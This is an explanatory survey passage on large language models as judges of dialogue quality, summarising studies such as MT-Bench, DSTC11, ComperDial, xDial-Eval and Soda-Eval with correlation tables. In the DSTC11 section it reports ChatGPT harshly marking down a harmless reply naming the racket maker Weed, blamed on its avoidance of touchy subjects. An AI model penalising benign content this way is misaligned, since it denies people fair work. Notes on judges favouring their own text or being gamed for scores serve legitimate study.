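Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested whether a judge does better when it has to give reasons. They used ChatGPT as the judge and averaged 20 of its answers to get each score. The figures below are Pearson correlations with human grades, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset.

| What the prompt asks for | Topical-Chat replies | News summaries |
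|---|---|---|
| Only a score | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| A score, in any form | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| A score, then an explanation | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Putting the analysis before the score gave 0.52 on the summaries, hardly better than explaining afterwards. If the benefit came from thinking the reply through, the order should matter more, because a language model writes from left to right and an explanation that follows the score can't have influenced it. Chiang and Lee suggest that the request for an explanation steers the model towards scores that are easier to justify. On Topical-Chat, removing the words "score only" helped as much, even though ChatGPT still mostly answered with a bare number.

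G-Eval has the model write its own evaluation steps, but these didn't reliably help ChatGPT. They improved its ratings of summaries on three of four qualities. For dialogue, they made no significant difference on three of four qualities and made ratings of the other worse. Chiang and Lee also couldn't reproduce G-Eval's published correlations for summaries, even from its released GPT-4 answers and code. Small differences in results between prompts in this literature are therefore weak evidence that one prompt is better.

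### A day of prompting against months of training

Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) compared the old and new methods directly in *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*. They entered the automatic metrics track of DSTC11, the 2023 edition of a dialogue research competition. They had spent months building metrics on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of the model behind USR, and then spent about a day writing prompts for ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). The winning prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5 on a named quality and adds, "Provide a single score and nothing else."

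| English test data, average Spearman correlation | Single replies | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Competition's baseline | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| XLM-RoBERTa metrics | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT, scores used directly | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT, weighted mix of scores | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT and XLM-RoBERTa together | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The combined system won the multilingual task on both single replies and whole dialogues. In the other task, which used paraphrased replies, it came first on single replies with a score of 0.49 but scored 0.30 on whole dialogues, below the baseline's 0.48. The months of training added almost nothing to ChatGPT's performance in English but helped more in Chinese and Spanish.

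The researchers also found that whenever ChatGPT and the human graders were more than three points apart, ChatGPT gave the lower mark. In one case, a chatbot had said that a firm called Weed made the first oversized tennis rackets. Weed is a real racket maker, and the human graders gave the reply 4.7 for appropriateness, but ChatGPT gave it 1 and objected to the word "weed". The researchers blame the training that teaches ChatGPT to avoid touchy subjects.

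### MT-Bench

At this point there was little reason to prefer GPT-4 for dialogue. GPT-3.5 had done just as well in G-Eval, and the DSTC11 winner used GPT-3.5 too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) probably did the most to make GPT-4 the usual choice. Later researchers often cite it to justify using GPT-4. For example, *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) cites it to justify having GPT-4 grade AI therapists on empathy.

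MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, after writing a travel post about Hawaii, a model must rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, picking the better one or calling a tie. The people cast about 3,000 votes.

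| First-turn answers | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people became famous, usually with the remark that people agree with each other less often, 81% of the time. The four-point difference is about as large as sampling error could produce, since the figures come from 859 and 479 votes. Even a real difference wouldn't mean that GPT-4 judges better than a person, because if two voters agree 81% of the time, somebody who always sides with the majority could agree with a random voter about 89% of the time.

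The headline agreement rate also depends on how far apart the compared models are in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close and nearly always when they were far apart. A benchmark that includes both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 has many pairs that are easy to judge, which raises the overall rate.

The paper's second dataset is more relevant to anyone hoping to use a weaker judge. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for one. On 3,000 of these votes, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after the two answers were swapped, so leaving out ties made the weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4.

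### How high the correlations can look

MT-Bench mostly tests an assistant's answers to requests. For small talk, Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues report the highest figures in this period in *ComperDial* (2024). They took 15 conversations between people playing made-up characters, and had 97 competition chatbots and two people write replies at the same seven points in each. Six trained graders scored all 10,395 replies from 1 to 5, mainly for how human they seemed. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, graded the same replies with a prompt that followed the graders' guidelines. The scores below for each GPT model are averages over three calls.

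| Spearman correlation with people | Per reply | Per system |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (compares a reply with a reference) | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| UniEval | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Averaging raises the per-system figures, so even BLEURT, a 2020 metric that judges single replies poorly, reaches 0.87. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71 per reply is still a strong result. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.67 on the Topical-Chat replies and 0.65 on the PersonaChat replies from the USR paper.

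Much of that strength comes from asking the judge the same question that people answered. Wakaki and colleagues also tried a G-Eval prompt that asks how engaging a reply is. With a single call per reply, the correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.68 for their own prompt with the same model and replies. A low correlation between a small judge and GPT-4 could also come from different instructions, so a fair comparison has to give both the same prompt.

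### Biases, and what to do about them

Zheng and colleagues also ran the best-known early tests of what sways a judge apart from quality.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same verdict after two similar answers swap places | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| Favours whichever answer comes first | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Prefers an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list | 9% | 91% | 91% |
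| Rates its own answers above how people rate them | win rate 10% higher | no | win rate 25% higher |

The test of whether GPT-4's verdict depends on the order of the answers is deliberately hard, because GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to each question and they were often nearly impossible to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking twice, with the order reversed, and declaring a winner only if both verdicts agree. This doubles the cost. Randomizing the order is cheaper and works on average over many comparisons. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Order has no effect when a judge scores one reply at a time, as in most dialogue studies.

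**Length.** GPT-4 preferred the padded list in 2 of 23 cases, and each of the other two judges did so in 21. The padding was pure repetition, so the test shows little about how they judge long answers that add new but unimportant material. The paper's only remedy is a line in the prompt telling the judge to ignore length, which the researchers didn't test.

Zheng and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding from their win rates that GPT-4 favours its own text, because it favoured some other models too and the data were limited. In the G-Eval paper, Liu, Iter and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher on average, even where people preferred the human ones. The gap was less than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and people barely agreed on which summaries were better. Neither paper offers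 a remedy, but Liu, Iter and colleagues warn against training a model on GPT-4's scores, since it could learn to raise them instead of writing well. The bias also matters for Soda-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote.

GPT-4 had another weakness that is easier to fix. It called wrong answers to maths questions correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem first and added its solution to the prompt, the failures fell to 3. This fix usually can't be used for small talk, because there is no single correct reply to add.

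### Why researchers wanted something else

By 2024, whole leaderboards relied on GPT-4 as their judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one, Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts against those of another version of GPT-4. But relying on one company's model had drawbacks.

The first problem was price, because asking again, reversing the order of the replies or adding examples all multiply the bill. Wakaki and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 better value, although GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more closely. Chiang and Lee didn't use GPT-4, and argued that a model most people couldn't access was "utterly unsuitable as an evaluation metric".

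OpenAI also has not released GPT-4's parameters, or weights, so nobody outside the company can run a copy, train it further for grading or examine how it reaches a score. G-Eval had to sample GPT-4 20 times per score to estimate probabilities that anyone can read directly from an open model.

The GPT-4 judge also varies by version. Zheng and colleagues used a March 2023 version for their examples and warned that later versions might not reproduce them. The therapy study used a June 2023 version, and ComperDial used one from April 2024. Researchers can request a dated version only while OpenAI offers it. If they request just "GPT-4", the judge may change from one month to the next, and an apparent improvement in a chatbot may then come from the change in judge.

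Privacy matters most outside research. Researchers can grade public test conversations, but a hospital that wants GPT-4 to grade its chatbot's real conversations would have to send patients' words to another company.

In 2023, open models were not yet ready to replace GPT-4 as judges. Chiang and Lee tried Falcon-40B-Instruct, which then topped a public ranking of open models, but dropped it because it couldn't follow the rating instructions well enough. Zheng and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to train Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, as a judge and called the first results promising. Other groups also trained judges that year, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists four of them: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J.

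## 2023 and 2024, open models compared by size and training data

Falcon-40B-Instruct, which failed as a judge in 2023 because it couldn't follow rating instructions, has about three times as many parameters as the largest small models. Size alone was evidently not enough. In January of that year, Huynh, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, had already compared size with instruction tuning. They gave each model a conversation, a reply and four graded examples, and asked whether the reply was a good one. Averaging their Spearman correlations with human grades over eight datasets gives these figures:

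| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 7 billion | no | 0.11 |
| TNLGv2 (Microsoft) | 6.7 billion | no | 0.21 |
| OPT (Meta) | 6.7 billion | no | 0.29 |
| TNLGv2 | 530 billion | no | 0.34 |
| Flan-T5 (Google) | 3 billion | yes | 0.51 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 175 billion | yes | 0.56 |

Flan-T5 beat TNLGv2 on seven of the eight datasets with less than a hundredth as many parameters. Instruction tuning may not fully explain this result, because Flan-T5's 1,836 training tasks included dialogue, while TNLGv2's developers had left natural dialogue out of its training text. TNLGv2 also did slightly better on the FED replies, where the researchers asked for a number and supplied three hand-picked examples. Its correlation with the overall grades was 0.475, compared with 0.445 for Flan-T5.

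When Huynh and colleagues gave the large model 12 examples instead of 4, chosen for their similar contexts, its correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.69 on one set of everyday conversations but fell from 0.19 to 0.11 on a set of conversations about emotions.

### A score from one word

In the eight-dataset test, Huynh and colleagues computed the score from the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, not from its written answer. They used the same ratio as UniEval, P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)). *InstructDial* (2022) had already done this with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on many kinds of dialogue task but not on evaluation. Its scores still had an average Spearman correlation of 0.465 with human relevance ratings, compared with 0.367 for the best older metric tested.

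The method suits weak models because it gets a score even from a model that would reply with a rambling paragraph, and its decimal scores rarely tie. But it ignores every first word other than "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.09 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.9, even though the model would start its answer with a different word 90% of the time. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a related problem with multiple-choice questions, where the first-word probabilities of instruction-tuned models poorly predicted the answers they went on to write.

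*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) later compared this score with two others from the same models, a written mark and a probability-weighted average like G-Eval's. The probability of "yes" was at least as good as written marks for picking the better of two answers. It did clearly worse at matching marks on a five-point scale, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, which can lower Pearson's correlation. The weighted average did well on both tasks, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also favours it over the single most likely mark.

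Written marks have the opposite weakness, because they often tie. Girrbach and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3 14B mark each answer in a pair separately, from 1 to 5. It gave the higher mark to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 41% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 88%.

### Thirty models and twelve datasets

During 2023, companies and universities released dozens of open models, many of them built on Meta's LLaMA. In December, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 of them as dialogue judges, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. The open models had 6 to 13 billion parameters, and 17 of the 28 were instruction-tuned.

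Six of the datasets contain single replies, about 3,900 in all, and the other six contain about 2,000 whole conversations. The judges scored replies on whether they were relevant, specific, interesting and understandable, and conversations on whether they were coherent, engaging, diverse and informative. They also scored both for overall quality.

ChatGPT and PaLM 2 wrote out scores from 1 to 5 for all five qualities at once, and the researchers averaged five runs. The open models didn't follow such instructions reliably, so the researchers asked them a separate question for each quality, such as "Is the response relevant to the context?", and computed the yes/no ratio from a single run. Part of the gap between ChatGPT and the open models may therefore come from the scoring method. Comparisons among the open models are safer because they were all scored the same way.

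People had graded only some of the qualities in each dataset, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the rest, using the same prompt they gave ChatGPT. GPT-4 supplied the labels for 13 of the 30 combinations of dataset and quality for single replies, and for 25 of the 30 for whole conversations. It graded each item five times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They report that the runs generally correlated above 0.65 with each other, and they treat this like agreement among human graders. But five runs of one model share its biases, so the correlation shows only that GPT-4 was fairly consistent.

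The study's main results are Pearson correlations averaged over the datasets, so they mix agreement with people and agreement with GPT-4. Only the correlations for the overall quality of single replies involve no GPT-4 labels, because people had graded that quality in all six datasets.

### What made a better judge

Three pairs of models come close to separating the effects of instruction tuning, size and training data.

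| Single replies | What changes | Average of five qualities, mixed labels | Overall quality, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B → Alpaca-7B | Instruction tuning | 0.075 → 0.326 | 0.018 → 0.386 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B → 13B | Size | 0.272 → 0.364 | 0.240 → 0.380 |
| Vicuna-13B → Tulu-13B | Instruction data | 0.296 → 0.444 | 0.309 → 0.488 |
| ChatGPT | | 0.554 | 0.542 |

All three gains also appear in the human-only column, so they are not a side effect of GPT-4's labels. ChatGPT's lead over Tulu-13B is smaller in that column, at 0.054 instead of 0.110.

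Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B after instruction tuning on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, so comparing the two shows the effect of tuning. Tuning raised the score on single replies and raised it more on whole conversations, from 0.161 to 0.525. But tuning didn't always help. MosaicML's MPT-7B fell from 0.150 to 0.120 on single replies after tuning. Untuned LLaMA-13B scored 0.353, higher than Vicuna-13B, a tuned version of the same model.

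**Size.** The study includes six families at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| 7 → 13 billion parameters | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.075 → 0.353 | 0.161 → 0.382 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.200 → 0.216 | 0.210 → 0.274 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.122 → 0.186 | 0.378 → 0.397 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (tuned) | 0.272 → 0.364 | 0.468 → 0.522 |
| Vicuna (tuned) | 0.201 → 0.296 | 0.441 → 0.415 |
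| Chimera (tuned) | 0.363 → 0.428 | 0.547 → 0.567 |

Nearly doubling the size of a tuned model raised its correlation by 0.07 to 0.10 on single replies. On whole conversations the gains were 0.05 or less, and Vicuna's correlation fell slightly. The original LLaMA, which is untuned, gained far more than any other family, but an untuned model's score depends heavily on whether it responds to the prompt as a question.

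**Instruction data.** Vicuna-13B and Tulu-13B both start from LLaMA-13B, yet they differ by 0.148, more than any tuned family gained from size. Vicuna's developers trained it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Zhang and colleagues credit Tulu's success to more varied data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, describe the mix they used for Tulu:

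- ShareGPT conversations, as for Vicuna
- FLAN V2 and CoT, which turn existing language datasets into instructions, with worked reasoning in the case of CoT
- Dolly and Open Assistant, which people wrote from scratch
- GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, which OpenAI models wrote

(Zhang and colleagues give a different list, which includes several collections that Wang and colleagues tested but left out of the mix.)

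Variety is a plausible explanation, but Tulu also had more data. Its seven collections add up to about 490,000 examples, of which ShareGPT supplied 169,000 after Wang and colleagues cut long conversations into pieces. The length of the answers may matter too. Answers in FLAN V2 average 31 tokens, while those in ShareGPT average 358. A model trained on short answers is probably more likely to reply to a yes/no question with "yes" or "no", which would make the ratio of the two a better score. If so, part of Tulu's lead comes from how well its training suits the test. Scoring both models by written marks as well would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do that.

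Wang and colleagues did run a controlled comparison, though on other tasks. They trained LLaMA-13B on each collection separately and on the full mix, then tested each version on knowledge, reasoning, languages, coding and open-ended requests. The version trained on ShareGPT alone averaged 42.0 out of 100, and the version trained on the full mix averaged 45.2. On the open-ended requests, GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The ShareGPT version won 70.5% of the time and the full-mix version 56.5%. The better judge therefore had different training data from the model whose answers GPT-4 rated highest.

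The models in each of these pairs differ in more than one way. The two LLaMA-2-Chat models come closest to isolating the effect of size, since Meta released them together. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the prompt to each model's own format, which is sensible but makes it harder to tell whether a model did well because it was a good judge or because it got a prompt that happened to suit it. Mendonça and colleagues examined size and model family again in 2024 with Soda-Eval.

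Zhang and colleagues also averaged the scores of the three best open models for each quality. Together, the three models matched ChatGPT on whole conversations (0.643 against 0.644) but fell short on single replies (0.496 against 0.554). Both of their figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the three models by their results on the same data.

### Agreement with people and agreement with GPT-4

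Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4 itself by comparing it and the other leading judges with human labels alone. They measured agreement as the average Pearson correlation over the five qualities.

| Human labels only | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.564 | 0.669 |
| ChatGPT | 0.479 | 0.627 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.452 | 0.597 |
| Tulu-13B | 0.361 | 0.595 |
| Chimera-13B | 0.354 | 0.573 |

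GPT-4 was clearly the best judge of single replies. It was weakest at judging whether a reply was specific, where it scored 0.342 and ChatGPT scored 0.408. Its lead on whole conversations is less certain, because human labels for those came only from the small FED dataset. On that dataset, GPT-4's correlation with human labels for overall quality was 0.744, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.81. ChatGPT's correlation was 0.715, well inside that interval.

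The published figures are also enough to calculate how well each judge agreed with GPT-4's labels alone. People graded the specificity of single replies in one dataset, and GPT-4 graded it in the other five. Tulu-13B's correlation with these labels averaged 0.427 over all six datasets and was 0.193 on the human-graded one, so its average over the other five was (6 × 0.427 − 0.193)/5, or about 0.47. The same calculation works for the other qualities that have both human and GPT-4 labels.

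| Single replies | Tulu-13B with people | Tulu-13B with GPT-4 | ChatGPT with people | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Specific | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Understandable | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

On relevance, a 13-billion-parameter open model agreed with GPT-4 about as well as ChatGPT did. On the other three qualities it was well behind.

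Both judges also agreed with GPT-4 more than with people on every quality. Part of this gap may exist because people and GPT-4 labelled different datasets. GPT-4's labels are also averages of five similar runs, so they contain little random error. But the models may also judge replies in similar ways, since Tulu was trained partly on text that GPT-4 wrote, and ChatGPT was given the same prompt that produced GPT-4's labels. A good correlation with GPT-4 on single replies therefore overstated how well these judges agreed with people. Tulu showed no such gap on whole conversations, where its average correlation was 0.56 with GPT-4 and 0.60 with people.

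FED has human labels for every quality, so Zhang and colleagues could rank the judges twice on the same items, by agreement with people and by agreement with GPT-4. For single replies, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.971 for overall quality and 0.950 for relevance. It was 0.551 for the specificity of replies and above 0.85 for every other quality, including those for whole conversations.

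That is good evidence that GPT-4's labels can separate strong judges from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable for individual replies, because the judges ranged from useless to fairly good, and judges that far apart are easy to rank. The low figure for specificity is a problem for the main results, since GPT-4 supplied the specificity labels for five of the six reply datasets.

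### Damaged replies

Zhang and colleagues then damaged good replies and conversations in 14 ways and counted how often a judge's score dropped by more than a set amount, usually 0.1 or 0.2. The results were uneven, as four examples show.

| Share of damaged items detected | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Tulu-13B | Chimera-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply swapped for a random one | 62% | 39% | 42% | 31% |
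| Reply altered to contradict the conversation | 53% | 10% | 52% | 54% |
| Part of the reply repeated several times | 13% | 14% | 6% | 7% |
| A line of the conversation swapped for a random one | 49% | 73% | 13% | 0% |

ChatGPT had the highest average correlation of the four models, but it missed nine in ten contradictions, while both small models caught about half. The small models did far worse when the damage was a single stray line in a whole conversation. Another small model, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, had the highest average on damaged conversations at 39%, compared with 35% for PaLM 2 and 22% for ChatGPT.

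Chimera-13B's 0% may understate its ability to detect incoherence, since its scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human coherence grades. A judge whose yes-probabilities all lie between 0.55 and 0.64 can score every damaged conversation below its original and still never show a drop of 0.1. Vasselli and colleagues later counted whether the score dropped at all, which is a fairer test for judges with a narrow range.

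### Conversations with a task

The datasets so far are mostly small talk. Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, studied conversations in which a user wants something done, with people rating from 1 to 5 how satisfactory the exchange was. On data from inside Amazon, models without training for the task had these Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

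| Family | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 or 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (untuned) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca (tuned) | 0.47 | 0.48 | – |
| Falcon-Instruct (tuned) | −0.02 | – | 0.41 |

The paper concludes that larger models judge better, but only the Falcon results support this, and the larger Falcon model is far too big to count as small. Size made little difference for Llama and Alpaca, and Alpaca-7B judged better than Falcon-40B.

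Despite its 0.41, Falcon-40B caught only 1% of the defective conversations when Jia and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or below as defects. It put the conversations in roughly the right order but rated them far too high.

The researchers then trained the models on human ratings from the same Amazon data, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. With the larger training set, Llama-7B rose from 0.00 to 0.64, level with Llama-13B and Alpaca-7B and slightly ahead of Falcon-40B at 0.61. Size and earlier instruction tuning no longer made much difference. An untuned model's near-zero score is therefore a poor guide to how well it could judge after training, at least on data like its training data.

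Adding graded examples to the prompt had less consistent effects. Jia and colleagues tried this with Falcon-7B-Instruct on four public datasets. On CCPE, a single random example raised the Spearman correlation from 0.21 to 0.44. On SGD, which has long conversations, the correlation fell from 0.34 without examples to 0.06 or lower with four. They recommend choosing examples that resemble the conversation being judged, although the random example gave the highest correlation on CCPE. These differences may be mostly noise. The recall figures for CCPE are consistent with a test set of 50 conversations, which would put the 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 correlation at about 0.18 to 0.64.

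Falcon-7B also had a higher correlation when it analysed the conversation before giving a mark (0.23) than when it gave the mark first (0.10). Chiang and Lee had found that the order hardly mattered when ChatGPT judged news summaries. Jia and colleagues noticed that when the small model gave its mark first, its reasons didn't always match the mark.

### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. *xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) took 18 English datasets with human grades and translated them by machine into nine other languages, keeping the original grades. The study tested models with 7 billion parameters, using the yes/no ratio again, and ChatGPT, which wrote out marks. It covered only the relevance of single replies and the coherence of whole conversations. These are Pearson correlations for relevance:

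| | English | Spanish | Korean | Hindi | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.365 | 0.346 | 0.424 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.337 | 0.269 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.218 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.065 | 0.084 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.565 | 0.510 | 0.416 | 0.355 | 0.465 |
| PoE, 0.55 billion parameters | 0.464 | 0.441 | 0.417 | 0.361 | 0.431 |

Alpaca-7B's correlation was about three fifths lower in Hindi than in English, while ChatGPT's was about a quarter lower. Translation quality may explain some of the drop, since bilingual speakers rated the Hindi translations lowest, at 4.17 out of 5. But both models were given the same translations, so the difference between them more likely reflects how little Hindi was in Alpaca's training data. Phoenix-7B, which had multilingual training, had a lower correlation than Alpaca in English, at 0.298,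 but a higher one in Hindi, at 0.214.

The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 beat ChatGPT in all four languages shown, though it was trained without any human or GPT-4 grades. Its 200,000 training examples included good replies and conversations as well as automatically generated bad ones, all translated into ten languages. PoE, an older kind of metric built on the multilingual model XLM-R, has about half a billion parameters. It was trained on similar examples and matched ChatGPT. Such training works best for relevance, because a mismatched reply is easy to make and is irrelevant almost by definition.

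When the models judged the coherence of whole conversations, fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2-7B's average from 0.121 to 0.386 but barely changed Alpaca-7B's, which went from 0.336 to 0.339. When the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on English examples alone, its average fell to 0.291. They suggest that Alpaca's instruction tuning had already taught it most of what the artificial examples could.

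## 2024, GPT-4 grades 120,000 chatbot replies

Most of the replies in the studies so far came from chatbots that are no longer used. In July 2024, Mendonça and colleagues argued that test sets built from such replies show little about how well a judge would grade a modern chatbot. Later that year they released an alternative, Soda-Eval, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, with GPT-4's grades for more than 120,000 of the replies.

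### Why the older test sets had aged

The July paper covers the FED and USR data and the test sets from two DSTC competitions. Nearly all the replies in these datasets come from old models, and many are so poor that a judge can get a good correlation just by identifying them. Only the newest set, from DSTC11, includes replies from ChatGPT.

The grading guidelines are also dated, since all four sets ask whether replies are fluent and relevant. Mendonça and colleagues asked two 2024 models the question about services, which Mitsuku had answered with "Is there only one?" Claude 3 Haiku called itself a kind of "digital concierge", and Llama-3-70B said it offered technical support. GPT-4 gave both replies 5 out of 5 for fluency and for relevance. Mitsuku's reply also got 5 for fluency, but it got 2 for relevance.

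To see what a judge should look for instead, three experts, two of them authors of the paper, rated 100 conversations from SODA, the collection that Soda-Eval later drew on. They found no fluency problems, but a majority judged 12 of the conversations incoherent. GPT-4, given the same guidelines, caught 2 of the 12 and flagged 4 others that the experts considered coherent. It therefore matched the experts on 86 conversations, while calling every conversation coherent would have matched them on 88.

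GPT-4 missed a contradiction in one conversation, where a speaker plans to move back to their home country and then reassures their partner that they won't be "moving to different countries". The experts gave the conversation 2 out of 5 overall and GPT-4 gave it 5. GPT-4 could also be stricter than the experts. It marked down a conversation about patenting a catalytic converter because catalytic converters already exist. The researchers count this as an error because that fact isn't common knowledge, but a user might want a judge to notice it.

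GPT-4's Spearman correlation with the experts' overall ratings was 0.38, whether the prompt came from G-Eval, from LLM-Eval or from the researchers themselves. LLM-Eval had reached 0.71 on FED's conversations. Part of the drop may come from the choice of conversations, because the SODA ones probably differ less in quality than FED's mixture of Mitsuku, Meena and humans, and a narrower range of quality lowers correlation.

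### Newer chatbots make different mistakes

For Soda-Eval, Mendonça and colleagues went through 100 SODA conversations by hand and noted what was wrong with the replies. They compared the results with those of *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022). In that study, students held 400 conversations with four of the best chatbots available in October 2021, and trained annotators then marked each chatbot reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as contradicting the user.

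| Share of replies | GPT-3.5 in SODA | Chatbots from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No issue | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |
| Other, such as lack of empathy | 6% | 13% |

The most striking change is the fall in relevance errors from 48% to 0%, but the 48% makes the older chatbots look worse than they were. Finch and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of replies were relevant. About 10% ignored the user, and between 10% and 20%, depending on the chatbot, brought in something unrelated, so at most 30% did either. Most of the remaining errors are probably changes of topic, because the comparison counts every one as a relevance error, even though people often change the topic without doing anything wrong.

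The common-sense row has a similar problem. For the older chatbots, it includes false statements of fact, and a model has fewer chances to make them in SODA's everyday chat.

The older chatbots also had to respond to real people for about 30 turns, while GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines in SODA and so never had to answer a remark it hadn't written. This must explain some of its advantage. Still, the older chatbots did have problems with relevance, and these were almost absent in SODA.

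The share of replies with a coherence error, such as a contradiction, was almost the same in both columns. This was despite SODA's conversations averaging only about eight messages, which leaves less to contradict. GPT-3.5 contradicted the speaker's own earlier words about as often as the other speaker's. It also made common-sense mistakes, such as having a character reveal a surprise party. A judge has to follow the whole conversation to catch a contradiction, but can often spot an irrelevant reply at once.

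### How SODA's conversations came about

In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) started from a database of everyday knowledge. One entry records that before somebody "moves a step closer to the goal", they need "to take the first step". A template turned this entry into two sentences about someone named Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded them into a short story in which a coach encourages her, then wrote a conversation between the two of them.

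Kim and colleagues generated 2.2 million conversations this way and discarded about 31% of them, including those with more than two speakers, violent content, or a non-human speaker, such as a broomstick. To reduce bias, they replaced every name with a random one from a list of common American names. Crowd workers preferred the resulting dataset, SODA, to the human-written DailyDialog on all six criteria, including naturalness.

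Mendonça and colleagues chose the 10,000 longest conversations from SODA's test portion because longer conversations give a speaker more opportunity to contradict something. The shortest of these have six turns, which must mean six exchanges, or about 12 messages, since the conversations average more than 12 graded replies each. Soda-Eval is therefore not a random sample of GPT-3.5's conversations, and its error rates may not hold for shorter ones.

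GPT-4 graded every message except the first in each conversation, because it had judged opening lines far too harshly in trials. It graded 122,648 replies in total, with 85,876 for training, 24,535 for validation and 12,237 for testing. One table in the paper gives the total as 132,648, which is exactly 10,000 too high for these three figures, so the table either has a mistyped digit or includes the ungraded opening lines.

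### What GPT-4 had to do

The researchers prompted GPT-4 to look for faults only in the latest reply, not in the conversation before it. The prompt included the list of issue types, an example of a faulty reply and an example of a good one. GPT-4 had to name and describe each issue before giving an overall score from 1 to 5 with a comment of at most 25 words. The researchers chose this order because it produced better assessments in early trials.

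| Issue type | What is wrong with the reply |
|---|---|
| Coherence | It contradicts or ignores something said earlier |
| Common sense | It lacks common knowledge or logic |
| Assumption | It assumes something the conversation doesn't support |
| Repetition | It repeats what somebody has already said |
| Engagement | It lacks an emotion or behaviour that the situation calls for |
| Antisocial | It is unsafe or inappropriate |
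| Fluency | It has typos or grammatical errors |
| Gender pronoun | A pronoun doesn't match the usual one for the name |
| Non-textual | It narrates actions or refers to things outside the text |
| Other | Anything else that lowers its quality |

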